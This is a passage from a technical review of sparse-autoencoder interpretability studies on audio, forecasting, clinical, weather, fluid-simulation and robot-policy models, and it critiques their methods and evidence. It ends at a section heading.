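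The automatic method joined a feature's active frames into two-second clips, which a captioning model described, and a language model then merged the captions. The method found features for sounds that the dataset's labels did not cover, such as ringing alarms and birdsong. But it labelled a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mostly from music and sound effects. This problem is smaller for a text model's features, because the language model that labels them also works with text.

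Aparin and colleagues labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. They then counted a frame as correctly classified if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because each frame has about 50 active features and only one of them needs the right label.

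A dictionary is more convincing if a second training run produces the same features. The study counts two features as the same if both are active on more than half of the frames where at least one is active. Two features that are each active on 300 frames would need to share more than 200. On recorded speech, the share of HuBERT features with a match in a second run was 7% at layer 1, 29% at layer 4, 48% at layer 7, 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. The paper's summary claim that over 50% of features are stable is true for only two of these five layers. On a collection of environmental sounds, the share was at most 44%. For Whisper, the study compared a finished dictionary only with an earlier stage of the same run, which is an easier test. At most 3% of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper.

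Identifying a property took far fewer features than removing it. One or two features were enough to tell one spoken vowel from the others, but the researchers had to delete 1,152 features, 19% of the dictionary, to erase the letter "A", and about 2,000 to erase accent. They contrast this with text models, where deleting tens of features can be enough to remove a concept such as gender. Some of the difference comes from the test, since deleting 160 to 400 features was enough to erase a vowel when the classifier penalised large weights. Still, each property of speech seems to be spread across many features, as one would expect if SAEs tile continuous quantities.

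The study also compared features with brain activity. Nineteen people had listened to 15 minutes of audiobook while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain signals (EEG). The researchers modelled the signal r at one electrode as a delayed and weighted copy of a feature's activation s:

r(t) = Σ w(τ)s(t − τ) + noise.

If the weight w at some delay τ clearly differs from zero, the feature and the brain signal are related. Among 1,000 frequently active features from each model, about 1% of Whisper's and 1.5% of HuBERT's met this criterion after correction for the number of tests. Many of these responded to particular vowels. The study does not compare the features with a simple measure such as the loudness of the speech, which might follow the brain signal just as well.

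### Stopping Whisper from transcribing noise

*AudioSAE* trained a classifier to predict from SAE features when Whisper would transcribe speech that isn't there, then pushed the 100 most informative features in the direction that made this less likely. Averaged over three collections of non-speech sound, the rate of false detections, where Whisper put the probability of "no speech" below 0.5, fell from 37% to 11%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Pushing three times as hard removed nearly all false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. On one of the collections, passing the activations through the SAE without steering had already reduced the false detection rate from 51% to 36%, so steering accounts for only part of the improvement there.

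In their later paper on Whisper hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale, with 26,963 non-speech test recordings. They counted a hallucination when Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below 0.6 or the average log-probability of its output words was above −1. The table shows their strongest usable settings, which changed 25 features in the small model and 10 in the large one.

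| | Small, before | Small, after | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate | 72.63% | 14.11% | 86.88% | 27.33% |
| Word errors, clear English | 3.50% | 4.45% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Word errors, harder English | 10.28% | 11.34% | 4.02% | 7.58% |
| Character errors, Chinese (FLEURS) | 21.96% | 79.01% | 9.29% | 59.92% |
| Character errors, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 66.24% |

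In English, the small model appeared to lose little accuracy, but the large model's error rate rose by more than half. In Chinese, both models became close to useless, which testing only in English would not have revealed. The researchers think this is probably because the SAE was trained without Chinese speech, so its reconstructions discard what Whisper needs for Mandarin. Inserting the SAE without steering had already made Chinese transcription worse.

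The hallucination rate itself needs care, because it depends on Whisper's confidence and nobody checked the transcripts. A method can lower the rate by disrupting the model as a whole. When the researchers steered the first layer of the small model, the rate dropped to 0.89%, but the word error rate on clear English rose to 124%. (It can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

The SAE made little difference for detection. Averaged over layers, classifiers on raw activations separated the recordings that caused hallucinations from the rest with an AUC of 0.76 in the small model and 0.77 in the large one, against 0.74 and 0.80 for SAE features. The SAE helped much more with steering. Without it, adding a difference of average activations to the last encoder layer of the large model only reduced the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 82.37%. But Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that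 fine-tunes a few attention heads in the decoder, did better than SAE steering on the one collection where both have results. Its hallucination rate was 15.51%, with 2.19% word errors on clear English, compared with 19.88% and 3.70% for the SAE.

### Accent in audio codecs

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how four codecs represent a speaker's accent. They averaged each codec's representation over a recording, trained SAEs on the averages in 16 configurations, and fitted a classifier to tell American from British speakers. They measured interpretability as the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal classes) on the sparse code minus its score on the original vector. A small drop means that a few active features are enough to preserve the accent, but not that any single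 feature represents a British accent. The study did not try to name individual features.

The more informative experiment split each sparse code into two parts. One recorded only the identities of the active features, and the other recorded only their strengths, sorted by size. With the sparsest codes and the smallest dictionary, the classifier's F1 for DAC, a codec trained to reproduce sound, fell by 10 points with only the identities and by 5 with only the strengths. For Mimi, a codec also trained to imitate a speech model, F1 fell by 8 points with only the identities and by 39, to near chance, with only the strengths.

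This affects how much labelling can describe, because the usual procedure looks at where a feature is active and so relies on which features are active, not how strongly. In DAC, much of the information about accent lies in the overall pattern of strengths, which no list of named features would describe. EnCodec lost less when it compressed the audio more. With the sparsest codes, it lost 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kilobits per second and 16 to 23 points at 12 kilobits per second. Wang and colleagues suggest that accent is easier to separate when the codec uses fewer codebooks (the lists of codes it chooses from).

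### Features in the Chronos forecaster

For forecasting models, researchers can generate time series with known properties and use those properties in place of written labels. Mishra did this for the largest version of Chronos, which has 710 million parameters and 24 layers each in its encoder and decoder. He trained SAEs at three points in the encoder and three in the decoder, with 49,152 features in total. He gave a feature a label such as "upward trend" or "seasonality" if its activation correlated strongly enough with that property in the artificial series.

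Only 17.2% of the features received a label. The share was 59.8% at the last encoder layer and 3.1% to 5.5% in the decoder. At a layer in the middle of the encoder, 1,024 features were labelled as detecting an upward jump in level, 45 as detecting seasonality and fewer than ten as detecting a downward jump. Mishra describes this layer as a centre for detecting change, but a real change detector should respond to jumps in both directions, so some of the 1,024 may simply respond to high values.

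He then removed features one at a time from the three encoder layers and measured the effect on the forecast with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted range of outcomes with what happened. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single value the score equals the absolute error. In a further test he removed features cumulatively, up to 64.

| Encoder layer | Median cost of one feature | Largest cost of one feature | CRPS, start to end of cumulative removal | Share of dictionary in use |
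| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 | 4.8% |
| Middle | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 | 23.3% |
| Final | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 | 54.0% |

All 392 single-feature removals made the forecast worse, including 200 in a larger test of the final layer. Mishra concludes that every feature he tested matters to the model and that the middle layer matters most. The larger test casts doubt on the first conclusion. Removing any one of the 200 features worsened the score by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, but removing all 200 together barely changed it, at 3.58 compared with 3.59.

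The SAE itself probably causes the performance loss. To remove a feature, Mishra replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compares the result with the original score. If the original score comes from the untouched model, each measured loss includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is removed. The right baseline is a run with the SAE inserted and every feature kept.

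A fixed penalty can't explain the wide range of effects in the middle layer, so some features there probably matter. But the most damaging single removal raised the score by 38.61, while the score after removing 64 features was only 25.32. Either the effects partly cancel or the measurements are noisy, since most of the tests used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. The comparison between layers is also uneven, because the cumulative test removes 64 features from each layer, which is about 16% of the features in use at the early layer, 3% at the middle layer and 1.4% at the final layer.

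### A forecaster that may not need superposition

If a network relies on superposition, a larger dictionary should recover more features. Yıldırım tested this on the one-layer PatchTST models, each trained on one of eight standard benchmarks. On weather and electricity data, the one-layer models forecast about as well as the published three-layer version. He used SAE dictionaries with 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the model had feed-forward units, and ran each model on the SAE's reconstructions.

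The size of the dictionary hardly affected the forecast error, which differed on average by only 0.214% between the smallest and the largest. On the four ETT benchmarks, which record the temperature and load of electricity transformers, 16 directions did as well as 128. Yıldırım concludes that good forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition, which could help explain why simple linear models are competitive with transformer models there.

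He also writes in his abstract that large parts of the larger dictionaries stayed inactive, but his results show this only for road traffic data, where 55% to 66% of features were inactive at three of the four forecast lengths. On the other benchmarks, at most 7% were inactive. The larger dictionaries also reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they captured additional structure, but it made little difference to the forecast.

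This experiment has little in common with Mishra's, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one study reports thousands of features and large effects while the other finds almost nothing to recover.

| | Mishra | Yıldırım |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Chronos, 710 million parameters | PatchTST with one layer |
| Training data | many kinds of series | one benchmark per model |
| Activations | mostly residual stream, 1,024 numbers | feed-forward units, 32 to 256 numbers |
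| Largest dictionary | 8,192 features | 128 to 1,024 features |
| Intervention | removing features | multiplying ten features by five |
| Measure | rise in forecast error | change in the forecast |

Mishra used one dictionary size, so his results don't show whether Chronos relies on superposition. Yıldırım did not try to name features. A model that forecasts many kinds of series is also more likely to store many features than one trained only on electrical transformer temperatures. Both results can therefore be true, and neither supports a general claim about forecasting models. Training dictionaries of several sizes on Chronos and comparing the forecasts on the same data would address the disagreement directly.

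The choice of SAE also matters. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on PatchTST and added a penalty for switching features between neighbouring patches with similar readings. On all four datasets, their SAE reproduced the model's forecasts more accurately than four standard types, reducing the error by 4.3% to 26.4%. Only their SAE had a final training stage that directly rewards accurate forecasts, which may explain part of this advantage. Liu and Xie warn that good reconstruction doesn't show what a feature means, and their SAE did not consistently score better on measures of meaning, such as how closely features followed slope or volatility. On the ETT data, roughly 200 to 300 of its features were active per patch, too many for a person to read as an explanation.

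### Intensive-care records

Hospital records present a different labelling problem, because a clinical event involves several measurements over several hours. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built this structure into the dictionary. Each of its 1,280 features has a short list of variables, such as blood pressure and a drug dose, and up to four time windows called islands. An island with centre μ and width σ gives hour t the weight

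exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²).

With a centre at hour 30 and a width of three hours, the weight is 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 33 and 0.14 at hour 36. A feature can then be described as a pattern in certain variables at a certain time.

Yeo and colleagues applied this to five types of model trained on two American databases with 28,626 and 46,140 intensive-care stays. From the first 48 hours of data, the models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week. A second network selected the features behind each prediction. To test the explanations, the researchers replaced the measurements ranked most important with the nearest other readings from the same patient and recorded how far the prediction moved. For four of the five models, the prediction moved further on average than with any competing method. For the discrete transformer, the average movement was 0.086,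 against 0.063 for the best alternative. For the fifth model, STraTS, it was 0.016 against 0.071. Yeo and colleagues attribute this failure to the way STraTS mixes information from different variables.

Four clinicians rated 30 of the feature labels for plausibility, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. A language model had written these labels, and a plausible label does not necessarily describe what the model uses correctly. A language model also turned the features into written explanations, which relied heavily on the labels. Without the labels, these explanations were no longer clearly better than ones based on a list of important measurements. The time islands mattered mainly for readability. Restricting each feature to a few variables made the explanations faithful, and removing that restriction lowered the score by 58% to 75%.

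*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on the input series itself and studies how changes in the SAE's features alter a model's predictions. The method doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it can identify which patterns in the data matter to the predictions but not how the network represents them.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A feature with a sensible label may reflect the data more than what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked words in new passages would activate them. Its scores were similar for trained and random networks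 in many settings, especially with larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and that a random network passes this sparsity on. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports little similarity between the features of trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues mention a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The scores can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones in some domains, but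 nobody seems to know whether sound and sensor data behave more like text or more like chess.

Features found in networks that process signals may reflect the input rather than anything the network learned. Pitch, loudness and volatility are properties of the input, and a network with random weights would probably preserve much of them. Recordings of laughter resemble each other before any network processes them, so a version of Whisper with random weights might also yield features for laughter, or for the vowel "A".

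The four audio studies and Mishra do not report this control. Wang and colleagues compare the sparse code with the codec's original representation, which measures what the SAE loses but not what the codec learned. Yeo and colleagues include randomly ranked measurements in their main comparison, which tests only the ranking. Yıldırım cites the finding by Heap and colleagues and therefore tests how features affect the forecast instead of how interpretable they look.

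That response is reasonable, since an untrained network has no good forecast or transcript to damage. The results on steering Whisper avoid the objection for the same reason, but the phoneme labels and the named sounds are still open to it. Fitting the same SAEs to a randomised encoder would be an easy way to check them.

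## Weather and fluid models: features that can be checked against known physics

Physicists have equations that the output of a weather or fluid model should satisfy, whatever the model's features mean. Air doesn't appear or vanish, so air that flows into a region from the sides has to leave upwards or downwards. The pressure at any height has to support the weight of the air above. Away from the equator, large-scale winds nearly balance the pressure differences that drive them. A researcher who changes a feature can therefore calculate whether the resulting weather is possible, which nobody can do for a transcript or a forecast of electricity demand.

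Even a model that forecasts accurately needs these checks, as the dispute over the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues showed. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) warn that a weather forecast can look plausible and still violate conservation laws. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, they define nine measures of physical consistency for weather models. Some track totals, such as the mass of dry air, which should stay constant over a ten-day forecast. Others compare quantities that depend on each other, such as wind and pressure. Because the real atmosphere also departs from ideal balance, especially in storms, they compare a model's departures with those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

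### What GraphCast's features respond to

GraphCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind with 36.7 million parameters. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, and it makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input. It is a graph neural network. Each of 40,962 nodes on a mesh around the globe has a vector of 512 numbers, and connected nodes exchange information in 16 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, much as in a transformer's residual stream.

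MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on layer 8 of GraphCast, using 40 years of weather data at six-hour intervals. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features, with 32 active at each node. Some features follow the time of day or the season, and others respond to tropical rain belts or deserts. Two follow the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather. But GraphCast receives the time of year and each node's position, and sea ice follows the calendar closely, so a seasonal feature for polar seas could produce the same match. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice would distinguish the two explanations. An SAE trained on a GraphCast with random weights also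 had daily and seasonal features, though these mostly marked fixed regions.

The evidence for tropical cyclones is stronger. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, but a classifier that used only SAE feature 3243 found them with an F1 of 0.48. The best of the 512 individual neurons scored 0.01. The SAE added less for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, since one neuron already scored 0.30. For high-pressure systems that stall and block the weather, no feature scored above 0.1.

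Feature 3243 is only one possible cyclone feature. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs at each of the 16 layers and compared them with 205 cyclones. At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 depending on the SAE's random starting point. In the first seven layers, the leading features matched the cyclone's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From layer 8 onward, they matched the later position better. A "cyclone" feature can therefore represent the current storm in an early layer and the predicted storm in a later one.

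Results also depend on how researchers summarise the activations. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) found no distinct cluster for storms in Microsoft's weather model Aurora, whose activations varied mainly with the season. However, they had only 17 storm days and averaged the activations over the whole United States, so a storm in one corner of the map would hardly have changed the average. Cheon (2026) argues in *Beyond Linear Superposition* that ordinary SAEs suit weather poorly because many phenomena begin at a threshold, but an ordinary SAE located the typhoon in that study equally well.

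### Strengthening a hurricane

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed feature 3243 during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At layer 8 of every forecast step, they replaced the activation h with

h + γzd,

where z is the feature's strength at that node, d is its direction and γ sets the size of the change. Wherever the feature is inactive, z is zero and nothing changes. This method also avoids the problem in Mishra's removal tests on Chronos, because it leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place and the model runs normally when γ is zero.

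In ten-day forecasts with seven values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5, a higher γ gave a stronger storm, with faster winds and lower central pressure. The highest value produced a runaway, unphysical storm. With the other values, Ida kept roughly its usual path and weakened over land. The forecasts still balanced pressure against the weight of the air and conserved mass about as well as the unmodified forecast.

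A stricter check applies to the winds that circle the eye:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Z is the height of a constant-pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 29° north and 100 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 40 metres per second requires the surface to rise by 1.9 metres per kilometre away from the eye, and a wind of 50 metres per second requires 2.9 metres per kilometre. An edit that raised both wind and slope by a quarter would therefore not satisfy the equation. For moderate values of γ, the wind calculated from the pressure matched the wind in the forecast.

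This is good evidence that the output is coherent, but weaker evidence about the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that later layers may have repaired an unbalanced state. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible. The team trained a linear map from each intermediate layer to the vectors that the model's decoder takes as input, then decoded the result into weather maps. In GraphCast and two other models, large-scale patterns were in balance throughout, while small-scale patterns came into balance only in later layers. The feature could therefore represent only "more storm here", with the rest of the network supplying the matching pressure and wind.

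### Convection, rotation and a feature tied to the mesh

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same SAE to study what drives a cyclone. They labelled each feature by the weather variable that was most unusual where it fired. To measure how strong a match could arise by chance, they rotated the weather around the globe in 127 ways, which keeps a feature's shape and latitude but breaks its link to the weather. On data with no true matches, this procedure labelled only 2.7% of features. As with signals that change smoothly over time, rotation is a stricter test than shuffling.

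They then reset one convection feature and one rotation feature to their usual levels on storm-free days. Across seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, this removed a median of 2.5 and 3.0 hectopascals (hPa), respectively, of the predicted fall in central pressure. One hPa is about a thousandth of normal sea-level pressure. Resetting control features, which fire equally often worldwide, removed less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storm, the control features fired at only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so there was little activity to reset. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether resetting another strongly active feature would have had the same effect.

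GraphCast usually underestimates such storms, and amplifying the features reduced the error. With the best strength chosen for each storm in hindsight, the median reduction was 51% for convection and 42% for rotation. Choosing the strength from the other six storms gives a fairer test:

| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
| --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
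| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Average error of the other storms added | 2.3 hPa |

The convection feature no longer helps, and the rotation feature does about as well as a simple statistical correction. All seven storms were of a kind that GraphCast forecasts as too weak, so almost any change that deepened them would have reduced the error. The results show that the rotation feature controls forecast intensity, but not that its weakness causes GraphCast's error.

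MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed features that follow GraphCast's mesh and have no physical meaning. Gu and Last confirmed six of them by rotating the input weather and checking that the features stayed in place. Removing one raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 19% after two days, whereas removing a feature fixed to land, with similar coverage, had almost no effect. An auditor who examined only features with physical labels would have missed one that matters a great deal for accuracy.

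### Air pollution

Physical checks are harder to use when the unmodified model already fails them. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Aurora that forecasts pollutants in 12-hour steps. They released AuroraScope, a set of 48 SAEs, one for each transformer block. The SAEs explain over 99% of the variance in the outermost blocks but only about 78% in the middle ones, where every position can exchange information with every other.

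To choose features for testing, Hu and colleagues calculated how much each one contributes at each position:

share = z²/‖h − b‖²,

where z is the feature's strength, h the activation and b the SAE's offset. They ranked all features by their highest share anywhere on the globe. They describe the share as a fraction between 0 and 1, but that holds only if the SAE's directions don't overlap. Two directions 120° apart, each active with strength 1, add up to a vector of length 1, so the formula credits each with the whole variance. At wider angles the share exceeds 1. The ranking may therefore favour features that largely cancel each other.

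They removed each of the top ten features everywhere, compared the forecasts after 12 hours, and described two cases in detail. Without feature 2712, the mean absolute change was 0.84 parts per billion (ppb) for surface ozone and 0.063 ppb for nitrogen dioxide. In single grid cells, ozone changed by up to 24 ppb and nitrogen dioxide by up to 57 ppb. The ozone changes differed sharply between land and sea and alternated over the oceans in a pattern resembling air circulation. Without feature 2866, the mean absolute changes were 0.82 ppb for ozone and 0.037 ppb for nitrogen dioxide. Some nitrogen dioxide changes were near apparent pollution sources, but they did not consistently match known cities or large emitters.

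Both features affect the forecast, but neither controls only one pollutant or process. The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the ranking favours large contributions and the study doesn't compare the features with random directions of the same size.

Chemistry should help to interpret the changes. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom, and nitric oxide reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide again. In steady daylight, the concentrations therefore imply a rate of splitting by sunlight:

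J ≈ k[NO][O₃]/[NO₂].

The formula is meaningless where a concentration is negative, and Aurora predicted negative concentrations over large areas. When Hu and colleagues added 5 ppb of each nitrogen oxide everywhere, predicted ozone fell in 89% of surface cells, as the reaction with nitric oxide would suggest, but in some places it fell below zero. Adding 100 ppb above Beijing unrealistically changed nitrogen dioxide as far away as India within 12 hours. Because Aurora already produces impossible chemistry, removing a feature may not be the cause of any that appears afterward.

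### Adding vortices to Walrus

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 40 blocks, trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. Two studies of its activations reached very different impressions of what it has learned. Both used a two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and the boundary between them may roll up into vortices. The flow obeys

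∂V/∂t + (V·∇)V = −∇p + ν∇²V and ∇·V = 0,

where V is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. The first equation describes how pressure and friction change the motion, and the second keeps the fluid from being compressed.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) calculated the difference between the last block's average activations for flows with vortices and for smooth flows. To steer the model, they scaled this difference by a coefficient α, added it to the block's activations at every step of a rollout, and rescaled the result to the activation's original length. When they instead subtracted the difference from the activations for a flow with two vortices, the vortices weakened steadily as α rose, and the flow was smooth at α = 1.0.

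Walrus predicts the change from one frame to the next, so an intervention that stopped all change would also prevent vortices. Adding the difference to a smooth flow is a better test. This produced slight rotation with α between 0.1 and 0.4, and well-formed vortices with α between 0.4 and 0.5. Similar directions sharpened or blurred the boundary between fluids, and made a vortex form earlier or later.

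In other systems, the vortex direction strengthened convection in a heated fluid, added rotation along shock fronts in a gas, and turned moving spots into spirals in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where nothing flows. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation. However, they don't report the effect of an unrelated direction of the same size, and the chemical system forms spirals by itself under other settings, so a different direction might also have produced spirals there.

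The most useful comparison is between two versions of the direction. The full version has a separate vector for each position, so it contains the average layout of the vortices it came from. Only the decoder follows the last block, so adding this layout there may come close to adding vortices directly to the output. The other version averages over positions and adds the same vector everywhere, so the location of any vortex must depend on the flow. This version produced a smaller and less well-formed vortex, even at an α of 0.7, but it is better evidence that the direction represents rotation.

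### Why a correlation of 0.85 is weak evidence

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, looked for features that appear without any labelled contrast. They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on block 20 and compared each feature's total activation over time with enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow. Vorticity is the local rate of rotation. If u and v are the velocities in the x and y directions, it is ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y, and enstrophy is

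E = ∫ω² dx dy.

In Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's reference simulation, the highest rank correlation between a feature and enstrophy was 0.85. They shuffled the enstrophy values over time and set a threshold of 0.30, which about 1% of the shuffled correlations exceed. About 225 features would therefore pass by chance, but about 2,250 (10%) did, although a figure caption gives 6%. They conclude that enstrophy does little to single out the features that matter.

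The equations explain why. For a flow of this kind with no outside forcing, in a box whose opposite edges join, they imply

dE/dt = −2ν∫|∇ω|² dx dy.

The right-hand side is never positive, so enstrophy can only fall. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and if a quantity always falls, ranking its values just ranks the time steps in reverse. Numerical errors aside, a correlation of 0.85 therefore shows only that the feature's total activation mostly declines during the simulation. Enstrophy from a different simulation also falls, so it would give the same score. Shuffling doesn't reveal this problem, because it destroys the steady decline that produces the correlation.

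The rate at which enstrophy changes is a more demanding target, since it need not move in one direction. The best correlation with it was 0.50, against a chance threshold of 0.48. (The higher threshold is odd, because shuffling the same number of time steps should give nearly the same threshold for any series.)

Maps of the activations gave no clearer answer. Some features covered one side of a boundary between layers or the middle of a channel, but these patterns could change completely between time steps. Feature 8245 marked similar regions in two simulations at step 15, but the similarity then disappeared. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say the SAE or the choice of layer may be at fault, rather than Walrus.

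### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Fear and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | last of 40 blocks | block 20 |
| Method | difference between two averages | SAE with 22,528 features |
| Input at each step | the model's own earlier output | frames from the simulator |
| Test | add the direction and look at the flow | correlate activations with enstrophy and look at maps |

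The difference in layers could explain part of the contrast. Small-scale structure formed in the late layers of the weather models that Beylich and colleagues decoded, and vortices in Walrus might also be easier to control near the output. But depth can't explain all of it, because the cyclone feature in GraphCast came from the middle of the network. Neither study of Walrus tested its method at the other's layer.

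The difference between the methods matters more. Averaging over labelled groups cancels most of what varies within each group, such as the stage of the flow, and always yields one direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to account for all of that variation. Vortices vary continuously in size, position and age, so an SAE may split that range among many features. Those features would then switch on and off as the flow evolves, which is what Rosenfeld and Sonnewald saw. The direction found by averaging can therefore make vortices appear even if no single SAE feature represents them.

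The methods also test different claims. Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change the output, while the correlation was meant to show that a feature tracks a physical quantity. The measured results are compatible, but neither shows that Walrus uses vorticity in its ordinary predictions. To compare the methods, researchers could calculate Fear and colleagues' direction at block 20, check which SAE features it overlaps with, and test whether those features are active where vorticity is high.

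### Whether a steered flow obeys the equations

Fear and colleagues asked whether Walrus responds to steering by creating a valid disturbance that then evolves correctly, by simulating altered but consistent physics, or by making the output look more like a vortex. They judged the results by eye. Some of the results suggested real physics, since velocity and pressure changed together and new rotation tended to appear where a physicist would expect it. Flows that were already close to forming vortices needed only weak steering. Those further away needed strong steering (a large α), which badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

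One result counts against a simple change in rotation. With the full version of the direction, negative steering turned the pressure pattern upside down instead of flattening it. The two equations for the flow together require

∇²p = 2(∂u/∂x · ∂v/∂y − ∂v/∂x · ∂u/∂y).

For fluid that rotates at a rate Ω without stretching, the right-hand side is 2Ω². This is positive whichever way the fluid turns, so the pressure is lowest at the centre. An isolated vortex with high pressure at its centre would violate the equation. But a small ripple on a sheared flow can have reversed pressure and still satisfy it, so a picture alone can't show whether a reversal is a violation. The averaged version of the direction did not produce this inversion.

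Even without steering, a flow predicted by Walrus can look right and still be physically wrong. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could see no error in its predictions one step ahead, but the flows had too little energy at middle scales and too much at small ones. Researchers could check a steered flow by calculating how much the two sides of the pressure equation differ, with and without steering, much as MacMillan and Ouellette did for Hurricane Ida. They could also stop steering once a vortex has formed and start the numerical simulator from that state, with the original viscosity. If the vortex develops in the same way in Walrus and the simulator, steering has produced a disturbance that the equations allow, but if it survives only in Walrus, the flow looks right without following the equations.

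## Feature dictionaries in robot policies: general skills or memorized demonstrations

Researchers can test a robot policy's features by changing them and watching what the robot does, though they have no equations to check the features against. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), they have mainly asked whether high scores come from general skills or from memorized demonstrations. Policies that complete over 90% of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark can fail almost all of them when the test conditions change, which suggests memorization. A feature dictionary might settle the question, because a feature for grasping should be active in many scenes, while a feature for one memorized demonstration should be active in very few.

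### Counting general and memorized features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and one on DROID. At each time step they averaged the activations of all image and text positions into a single vector. They then calculated four statistics for every feature:

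- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once;
- onset count o, the number of times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active;
- peak strength a, its highest activation in an episode, averaged in the same way;
- run length r, the average length of an active stretch as a fraction of the episode.

A grasping feature should switch on briefly whenever the robot grasps something, which gives it high coverage, several onsets and short runs. A feature specific to one demonstration should stay on through most of that demonstration and rarely switch on in others.

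For each dataset, the researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand, leaving out ambiguous ones, and fitted a logistic regression to the four statistics. The resulting scores are

LIBERO: s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

DROID: s = −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r.

A positive score means that the feature is more likely general than memorized. The LIBERO formula also served for OpenVLA.

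| Policy and data | Active features in one middle layer | Called general | Called memorized | Memorized, all tested layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |

A memorized feature can still be easy to interpret. In a random sample of 120 features, the researchers could match 95 to a recognisable event or visual state.

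The general features described in detail look convincing. In the LIBERO model, feature 1129 switches on when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it fires twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. In the DROID model, feature 158 marks the steps within a task and fired 16 times while the robot moved eight bottles. Feature 586 responds to pinching thin things such as plate edges and sugar packets, and about half as strongly to wider grasps, so it may represent how wide the gripper is open.

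### Hovering and skipped grasps

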